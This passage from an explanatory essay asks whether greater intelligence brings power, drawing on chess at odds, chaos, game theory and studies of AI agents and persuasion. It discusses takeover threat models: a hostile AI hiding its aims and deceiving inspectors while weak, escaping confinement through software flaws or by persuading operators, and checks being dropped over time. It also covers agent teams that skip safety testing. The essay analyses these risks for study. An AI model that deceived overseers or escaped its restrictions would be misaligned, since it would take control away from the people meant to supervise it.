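A weakness is also harmless if opponents can't exploit it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position where White has extra pieces but no way through. Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White, though a beginner can see that the game is a draw. Such positions are rare and hard to force, so Stockfish still beats every human.

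### When there is little left to improve

Extra skill is useless in a game that people already play perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, which is Grace's example. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent, because there is no pattern to predict. Draughts, or checkers, also has a limit to useful skill, although it is far above the level of most players. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no future program can beat one that already plays perfectly.

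Chess can be played much better than humans play it, since Stockfish is some 800 points stronger than the best human ever was. But it may not be possible to play much better than Stockfish. Joshi notes that draws dominate at the top level, and most games are drawn when Leela plays itself with ordinary search.

At large odds, a program's success depends on its opponent making mistakes. A participant in the 2026 discussion points out that Leela cannot win or even draw at queen-for-knight odds unless the human makes one. Greater skill would not let it beat someone who made no mistakes. The human can leave fewer chances for mistakes by exchanging pieces, while Leela avoids exchanges to keep the game difficult.

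Luck also limits skill. If chance alone decides 80 percent of games and the better player wins the rest, even a perfect player wins only 60 percent overall. That player could not rely on skill to win one particular game, but would almost certainly win more than half of a thousand games.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially, so prediction soon fails even if the forecaster knows the laws exactly. The weather is the standard example. If the smallest error that would ruin a forecast is R times the error in the first measurements, and errors double every d days, the forecast is useful for

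d × log<sub>2</sub>(R)

days. Suppose errors double every day and the first measurements are 1,000 times as accurate as they need to be for today's forecast. The forecast is useful for about ten days. An eleventh day requires measurements twice as accurate, and a twentieth requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate. For a 30-day forecast, they would have to be a million times as accurate.

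Real weather is probably even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measuring small features therefore extends forecasts by less than the last, and the limit for detailed forecasts is probably about two weeks.

A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the available measurements, but could not deduce information that nobody had collected. In a contest that depended on next month's weather, the more intelligent side would have little advantage. Some human affairs may be similarly hard to predict, if a chance meeting or one person's illness can change the course of a war.

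However, an agent can often control something it can't predict, so chaos hinders detailed long-range plans more than it hinders an agent that can observe and react quickly. Nobody can say exactly how a broom balanced on a hand will fall, but a person can keep it upright with small corrections. A farmer can build a greenhouse instead of forecasting the rain. A chaotic system's sensitivity to small changes even becomes useful if the agent can measure the system well. In the 1980s NASA engineers used several passes close to the Moon to send the spacecraft ISEE-3 to a comet with very little fuel.

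Chess at odds is hard in a different way. Leela's positions are complicated, but both players can see every piece, so the player who calculates further gains an advantage.

### When it helps not to reason

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose the scores are:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 | −1 |
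| You go straight | 1 | −10 |

In the game of chicken, if you are certain that the other driver will go straight, your best choice is to swerve and lose one point instead of crashing and losing ten. A driver who visibly cannot change course, perhaps because the steering wheel has come off, beats any opponent who reasons correctly. The opponent loses because they can understand the situation and respond. Hinton's example of a baby controlling its mother is similar, since she can't persuade it to stop crying and has to give in.

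This doesn't always favour the less intelligent driver. A clever driver could remove their steering wheel first, or see the danger early enough to avoid the road. And if both drivers commit at the same time, both crash. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, and people may find it easier to believe that a simple opponent won't back down.

### Why simpler reasoners can survive

Better reasoners do not necessarily displace everyone else, even over many generations. In *Evolution of Smart<sub>n</sub> Players* (1993), the economist Dale Stahl modelled a population in which some players always follow one strategy and others work out what to do by reasoning about less sophisticated players. Players with bad fixed strategies disappear, but those whose fixed strategy happens to be right do as well as the reasoners and survive alongside them. If reasoning uses up resources, these players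 do better than the reasoners.

Erik Mohlin found in *Evolution of Theories of Mind* (2012) that players who reason to different depths can also coexist. In his model, a shallow reasoner chooses the best reply to an opponent who acts at random, and a deeper reasoner chooses the best reply to a shallow one.

Chicken shows how this can happen. Against a driver who swerves half the time, going straight earns an average of −4.5 and swerving earns −0.5, so shallow reasoners swerve. Deeper reasoners expect this and go straight. When they are rare, they nearly always meet someone who swerves, and they spread. But as they spread, they meet and crash into each other more often. If a share x of drivers goes straight, the average scores are

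going straight: (1 − x) − 10x = 1 − 11x

swerving: −x

These are equal when x is 10 percent, so the deeper reasoners spread until they make up a tenth of the population and then stop. At that point everyone scores −0.1 on average. A genius who knew the exact proportions would score the same, because both choices are equally good.

A driver who could tell the two kinds apart would do much better, scoring 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by going straight against the 90 percent who swerve and swerving for the rest. But if most drivers could recognize someone who never swerves and give way, the population would be worse off, because never swerving would become the winning strategy.

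These models assume that people play the same game for generations, which gives simple players time to find a strategy that works. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2016), Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson studied what happens when the game keeps changing. The simpler players learn what to do in each game separately. The more sophisticated players learn what their opponents want by watching them choose, and use this to predict what those opponents will do in games that nobody has played before.

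Suppose every game has four possible endings, each of which can be any of 10 outcomes. That makes 10,000 possible games, but only 45 pairs of outcomes to compare. Someone who knows which outcome in each pair an opponent prefers can predict the opponent's choices in all 10,000 games. With 20 outcomes, there are 160,000 games but only 190 pairs. As new outcomes appear, the simpler players fall further behind.

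Robalino and Robson found that sophisticated players take over if new outcomes appear too fast for simple players to keep up, but slowly enough for sophisticated ones to do so. This remains true if sophistication carries a slight disadvantage. Strategic intelligence is therefore most valuable in changing conditions, and matters much less in a contest that has stayed the same long enough for everyone to learn the right response. Sayol's findings on birds suggest that intelligence more generally is also most valuable when conditions change.

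### What a chessboard leaves out

In a real conflict, the disadvantage could be much larger than a missing queen. titotal notes that a hostile AI system discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on humans for its electricity and computers. A player with an extra queen has only 30 percent more material, and human armies have often beaten forces that outnumbered them by more than that, though being outnumbered can still be a serious disadvantage in war.

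But titotal also thinks several features of the real world favour the more intelligent side, including secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies. In chess, pieces never change sides, and a player can gain new ones only by promoting a pawn. In a real conflict, a side that starts with little can recruit allies or earn money, so a small early success can reduce its disadvantage. Both sides have these opportunities, however, and titotal suggests that people might defeat a hostile system with the help of a less intelligent one they could control.

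Chess players also know that a game has begun, but a reader of titotal's post argues that a superhuman machine would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so humans might never get to use their greater resources. To do this, the machine would have to deceive people while it was still weak, when they could inspect it and test copies of it, which is how the Go researchers found KataGo's blind spot.

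Chess also allows more practice than war. Leela's networks became good at odds chess by playing hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of humans. A machine could not fight humanity repeatedly to learn which mistakes people make. It could practise in simulations, but it might learn to exploit errors that only simulated people make. Humans would also have little practice. Xiong won the 2026 challenge after losing on the first day, but humans might not get another chance after losing in a real conflict.

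## Which findings carry over to AI systems

A finding about animals or people applies to AI systems only if its cause exists in AI systems too. For example, large-brained mammals are vulnerable to hunting because they breed slowly, but anyone with enough computers can copy an AI system in minutes. Other findings carry over more easily. Conquerors have won by recruiting allies, and an AI system that can talk and pay people might do the same.

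### Costs and copying

A large brain is a net disadvantage for most animals because they have to find the energy for it and raise fewer young. Larger AI models also cost more to run, but their owners pay. An owner with $1,000 an hour to spend can run 1,000 copies of a model that costs $1 an hour, or 100 copies of one that costs $10. Owners therefore still have to choose between numbers and intelligence, but they will keep running the expensive model as long as customers want work that ten copies of the cheaper one can't do. Unlike a raven, which finds its own food, a model stops running when its owner stops paying for computers, so its cost also gives the owner power over it.

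Hendrycks points out that people need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise and educate it, and that the child inherits only half of each parent's genes. An AI system could make perfect copies of itself without limit. Animals that multiply fast enough to withstand human attack, such as rats, are usually not the most intelligent, but a program could be highly intelligent and multiply faster than rats.

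Each running copy of an AI system needs a chip and electricity, which people make and mostly control. Identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so an attack that defeats one, like the trick that beats the Go program KataGo, will usually defeat them all. Malaria, by contrast, survives new drugs because a few parasites happen to be resistant.

Hendrycks also expects machines to benefit from the speed of computer chips. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to think during each second of a negotiation. Current language models are much slower than that, because producing each word takes an enormous number of chip operations. They write perhaps tens of times faster than people speak, which is still a large advantage when time is short, as odds chess shows.

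Competitive exclusion occurs only when two populations need the same resources. AI systems need electricity, chips and land but not food, and people can build more power stations, whereas Neanderthals could not increase the supply of reindeer. It would carry over to AI if machines used so much land and energy that too little was left for people, or if they took over the work most people do for a living.

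### Culture from the written record

Children take years to absorb what their society knows, while a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets much of it from human writing before anyone uses it. But people also learn by copying habits, as Grace notes, and some knowledge exists only in objects. A factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the people who built it, even if nobody could write that thinking down. Grace expects AI systems to have access to such knowledge too, if people give them the same opportunities as humans.

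*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models to markets and other systems that organize and pass on what people know. Such technologies depend on people to perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. On this view, language models resemble the copiers in Rogers' model, who spread information that others collected. The comparison fits a chatbot that repeats information from its training data better than it fits a system that can add new knowledge by running experiments or checking proofs.

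In Henrich's model, human populations need many learners to keep a difficult skill because people copy imperfectly. A program can be copied exactly, so a single stored copy is enough to preserve the skill. AI systems therefore could not lose a skill the way the Polar Inuit lost kayak-building after an epidemic.

Sharing new discoveries is harder. In the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) did not share their reasoning or chat history and could communicate only through messages and shared files, much as human colleagues do. A developer can later train a new model on what thousands of agents have learned, and every copy of that model will then have the lesson, which no human teacher can achieve. But the developer decides when to do this and which lessons to include.

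### One clever machine is not a society

If human power comes mostly from accumulated culture, we should not expect a single machine to match it. Grace argues that a machine twice as clever as any person would not have technology twice as good. Everyone buys from the same shared stock of technology, and even twice one person's contribution adds almost nothing to it. At most, the machine could buy a larger share. Grace estimates that expecting one such machine to outdo the Manhattan Project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

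Grace allows for exceptions where few people work on a problem or success depends on the best of them. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9. Adding mathematicians doesn't help with a problem of difficulty 10, so humanity as a whole can't solve it. The first machine to solve it surpasses all of humanity, although it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

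Thousands of copies of an AI system could divide up work as the Manhattan Project's staff did, and Grace accepts that many systems together could outdo a large number of people. If their combined ability were slightly greater than von Neumann's, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if it equalled that of a million human civilizations, they probably could. The total amount of thinking therefore matters as well as the intelligence of each system. What the thinking is used for also matters, because most of it may go to tasks that the systems' owners assign.

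### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

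This is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The Manhattan Project took almost 700 times as much, roughly 300,000 person-years if we count 100,000 people for three years. An agent may accomplish more or less in an hour than a mathematician does, but by this rough measure the agents were closer in scale to a large research institute than to a society.

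The result shows that many copies can achieve together what human mathematicians had not. But it is the kind of exception Grace described, because one success is enough and few people can contribute. Mathematics also needs no materials, whereas most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, and more thinking would not have replaced them. The agents also started from what mathematicians had already discovered. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

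The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

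The best agent matches professionals on two fifths of these projects and falls short on the rest. But no freelancer could do as well across so many fields, so a single person is a poor comparison for even a single agent. The index is weak evidence about power, because a client chooses each project and whoever runs the agent gets paid.

### Teams that check less

Many copies of a capable model do not automatically make a capable organization. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

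Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average cost per patient would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In a second task, recommending news articles, avoiding misinformation conflicted with attracting views.

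| Claude model | Team's safety score below a single agent's, sepsis | Same, news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12–17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12–17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12–17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a model's ability did not predict how well its copies worked together.

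On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover that it harmed patients, and try to fix the problem. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Each programmer kept to its own part, and none took responsibility for the whole program. The same behaviour appeared on the news task but explained less of the gap.

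Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This is ordinary good management. Human organizations often have to learn such lessons separately, but an owner of AI teams who discovers this one can add it to the instructions of 10,000 teams at once.

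The experiment measured how teams balanced two goals, not how much they could achieve. A team that misses sepsis cases to save money may still be very productive. But a large project needs someone to notice when parts that work separately fail when combined, and these teams often had no one who did.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Negotiations between AI agents are direct contests in which researchers can give one side a stronger model and keep everything else the same. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over the prices of real products such as cars and electronics. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices both as buyer and as seller, and the much older GPT-3.5 got the worst. Among six versions of the Qwen2.5 model, the larger ones got better deals.

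The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller altered the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer was GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer altered it by at most 2.6 points when the seller was GPT-3.5. Hard bargaining could also lower a seller's total earnings, as o3 closed relatively few deals and earned less overall than GPT-4.1.

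In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees without consulting them. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, where the average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

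People barely noticed which model they had. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. They rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. A side that doesn't know it is losing has no reason to demand a better agent or stop trading, so small losses could continue for a long time.

Other experiments found a weaker link between ability and bargaining success. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that larger models did better within Google's Gemini series but not consistently across all the models tested. In its simulated markets, every model got worse results as a buyer when the seller had a monopoly.

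Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the total value of a deal separately from each side's share. In 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, the most capable models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible joint value and the least capable 91.0 percent. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, while the most capable never did. Among models from the same developer, the stronger one tended to get the larger share. This pattern did not hold across developers. The top Qwen model, for example, was highly capable but was the weakest seller.

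The strongest influence on the split was patience, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. In Ariel Rubinstein's classic model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal less valuable to them. If δ<sub>b</sub> and δ<sub>s</sub> are the fractions of the value that the buyer and seller keep after a round, a buyer who makes the first offer gets

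(1 − δ<sub>s</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>b</sub>δ<sub>s</sub>)

of the total.

| Buyer's loss per round | Seller's loss per round | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 20% | 71% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% |

Both sides in this model already reason perfectly, so greater intelligence would not help the less patient one. Liang and Xu's negotiations were more complicated, because the buyer knew the demand for the product and the seller did not, but patience still mattered most. The agents' instructions set their level of patience, so whoever wrote those instructions influenced the split more than the choice of AI model did.

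These experiments support the weak reading of the premise but provide little support for the middle one, since patience and having a monopoly often mattered more than intelligence. The agents could only haggle, though. Outside the experiments, a more intelligent agent might find another supplier and no longer need the monopolist.

### Persuading people

A machine without hands or legal rights would need people to act for it, so its power could depend on how persuasive it was. In an experiment Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, 24 language models of very different sizes wrote political messages, which the researchers showed to about 26,000 Americans. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. This difference disappeared once the researchers took into account whether the messages were coherent and on topic, which the best models already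 managed every time.

In a second study that year, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models hold conversations with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Both mattered more than the model's size or tailoring the message to the individual. The models persuaded mainly by presenting a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

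Size is an imperfect measure of a model's intelligence, just as brain size is for animals, so these studies do not show that intelligence adds nothing. They also measured changes in opinion after a single message or conversation. Getting a guard to unlock a door is much harder, though a machine could spend months choosing the right guard. A machine that can copy itself also doesn't need to be very persuasive. If it persuaded 2% of people, it could change two million minds in 100 million conversations, enough to decide many elections.

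### Who holds the authority

Several critics think the crucial question is how much authority people give AI systems, not how intelligent the systems become. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. On this view, human power has grown through knowledge and tools, not better brains, and AI is another tool that adds to the power of whoever controls it. They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. Each system would get only the access its task requires.

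Hendrycks's argument about competition is a strong reply. A company may check its AI system carefully at first, but after a year without mistakes the checks look like a waste of money. Rivals who drop them move faster, so the company drops them too, and eventually gives the system a bank account and the authority to hire and fire. The system can gain this power without outwitting anyone. Once power grids and financial systems depend on AI, switching it off may also be too disruptive.

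Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but think that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects. They note that people resist self-driving cars although the cars are safer than human drivers, which shows that a society can withhold authority from a machine that performs better. But withholding it is easier with cars, because a city that keeps human drivers doesn't lose its business to a city that allows self-driving ones. A bank or an army may have less choice if its rivals hand decisions to AI.

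They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When leading agents wrote research papers in their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this view, since a computer could check it. The Remote Labor Index fits less well, because people have to judge much of the work it covers, and the best score still rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But that work is less open-ended than research, because a client's brief specifies what the agent should produce, while a researcher has to decide what is worth studying.

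Authority on paper can also differ from control in practice. Atahualpa kept his title and his generals' obedience for months while Pizarro decided what orders he gave. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan, in an interview, describes AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most or all of their big decisions, and that this hardly sounds like normal technology. A chief executive who always follows the machine's advice still has the authority to refuse it, but cannot use that authority very well if they no longer understand the business well enough to judge the advice.

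### People with AI tools

Humans will also have AI, which the comparison between humans and AI leaves out. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare two hypothetical firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one consisting entirely of AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage.

They distinguish between short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where people can judge the product on its merits, and long-term goals, such as leading a country, where nobody can judge a strategy until its results are known. They think intelligence helps less with long-term goals because the distant future is too unpredictable. As evidence, they cite the Swedish data in which doctors outscore chief executives and politicians on intelligence, but those data leave open whether a more intelligent leader would do better.

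Barak and Edelman also think it is hard to train a system for long-term goals if it learns only from whether it eventually succeeds. If each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the system will get through 10 steps 35 percent of the time but 100 steps only 0.003 percent of the time, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. If the chance of a dead end falls to 0.1 percent per step, it will get through 100 steps about 90 percent of the time. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore make much longer plans possible. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and agents have since become far more reliable.

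Chess counts against Barak and Edelman's argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs alone, but Barak and Edelman acknowledge that the human is now presumably unnecessary. They would reply that business and politics are much less predictable than chess. One of their readers objects that a machine would need to find only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

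Grace also thinks people with tools could keep up with AI systems in the decisions that matter most. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic has an advantage when buying groceries but not when buying a house, because anyone buying a house will use a calculator. Fully automated systems should have their largest advantage in fast, frequent decisions. But some conflicts, such as cyberattacks, consist largely of such decisions. Employers may also prefer people with AI tools to a slightly better AI agent if they can't tell what the agent is really trying to do, though this preference would become expensive if the agent were much better.

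### Automated firms

The automated firms that Patel expects to outcompete their rivals would do so by selling better or cheaper products, without any machine having to deceive or overpower anyone. One machine's difficulty in understanding the world would also matter less, because many firms could try different strategies and customers would choose among them.

If people own these firms, the owners gain power when the firms succeed. Grace notes that AI systems probably won't receive wages, since they don't need pay as motivation, so they couldn't build up fortunes of their own. Most of what the systems discover would go into products that anyone can buy. This arrangement would make some people much more powerful than others, but would not by itself let AI systems rule people.

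Grace also observes that the usual argument for AI risk seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet people have kept them more or less under control, possibly because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, report crimes or resign. A fully automated firm would lack that safeguard. Its human owners could still shut down the machines that ran it, but only if they understood what the firm was doing and were willing to lose the profits.

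### Would limits on access hold?

Yudkowsky and Soares think restrictions would fail against a machine much more intelligent than people. Owners connect AI systems to the internet to make them useful, and a connected machine could earn or steal money and then pay people to do physical work. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account. However, its creator controlled the money, so the chatbot had no power to spend it.

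They also expect a superhuman machine to find methods that its guards can't imagine and so can't block, because the methods rely on facts the guards don't know. Yudkowsky compares this to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. A craftsman could build it from the plans and still not expect cold air to come out, because he wouldn't know that compressing and expanding a gas changes its temperature.

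But someone had to discover those facts by experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that good prediction requires experiments. A machine without a laboratory would have to persuade people to do them or find what it needed in published results. It would not need a laboratory, though, to look for flaws in the software that confines it. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI tools to write software with a mathematical proof of its security. That would leave fewer such flaws but would not stop a machine from persuading its operators.

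Every organization with a dangerous system would also have to maintain its restrictions, just as Alberta has to keep inspecting for rats. Suppose 20 companies each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of a serious lapse. The chance of at least one lapse within ten years is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 percent. A lapse would not necessarily lead to a takeover, because an escaped copy would still need chips and electricity, and its pursuers could have AI systems of their own.
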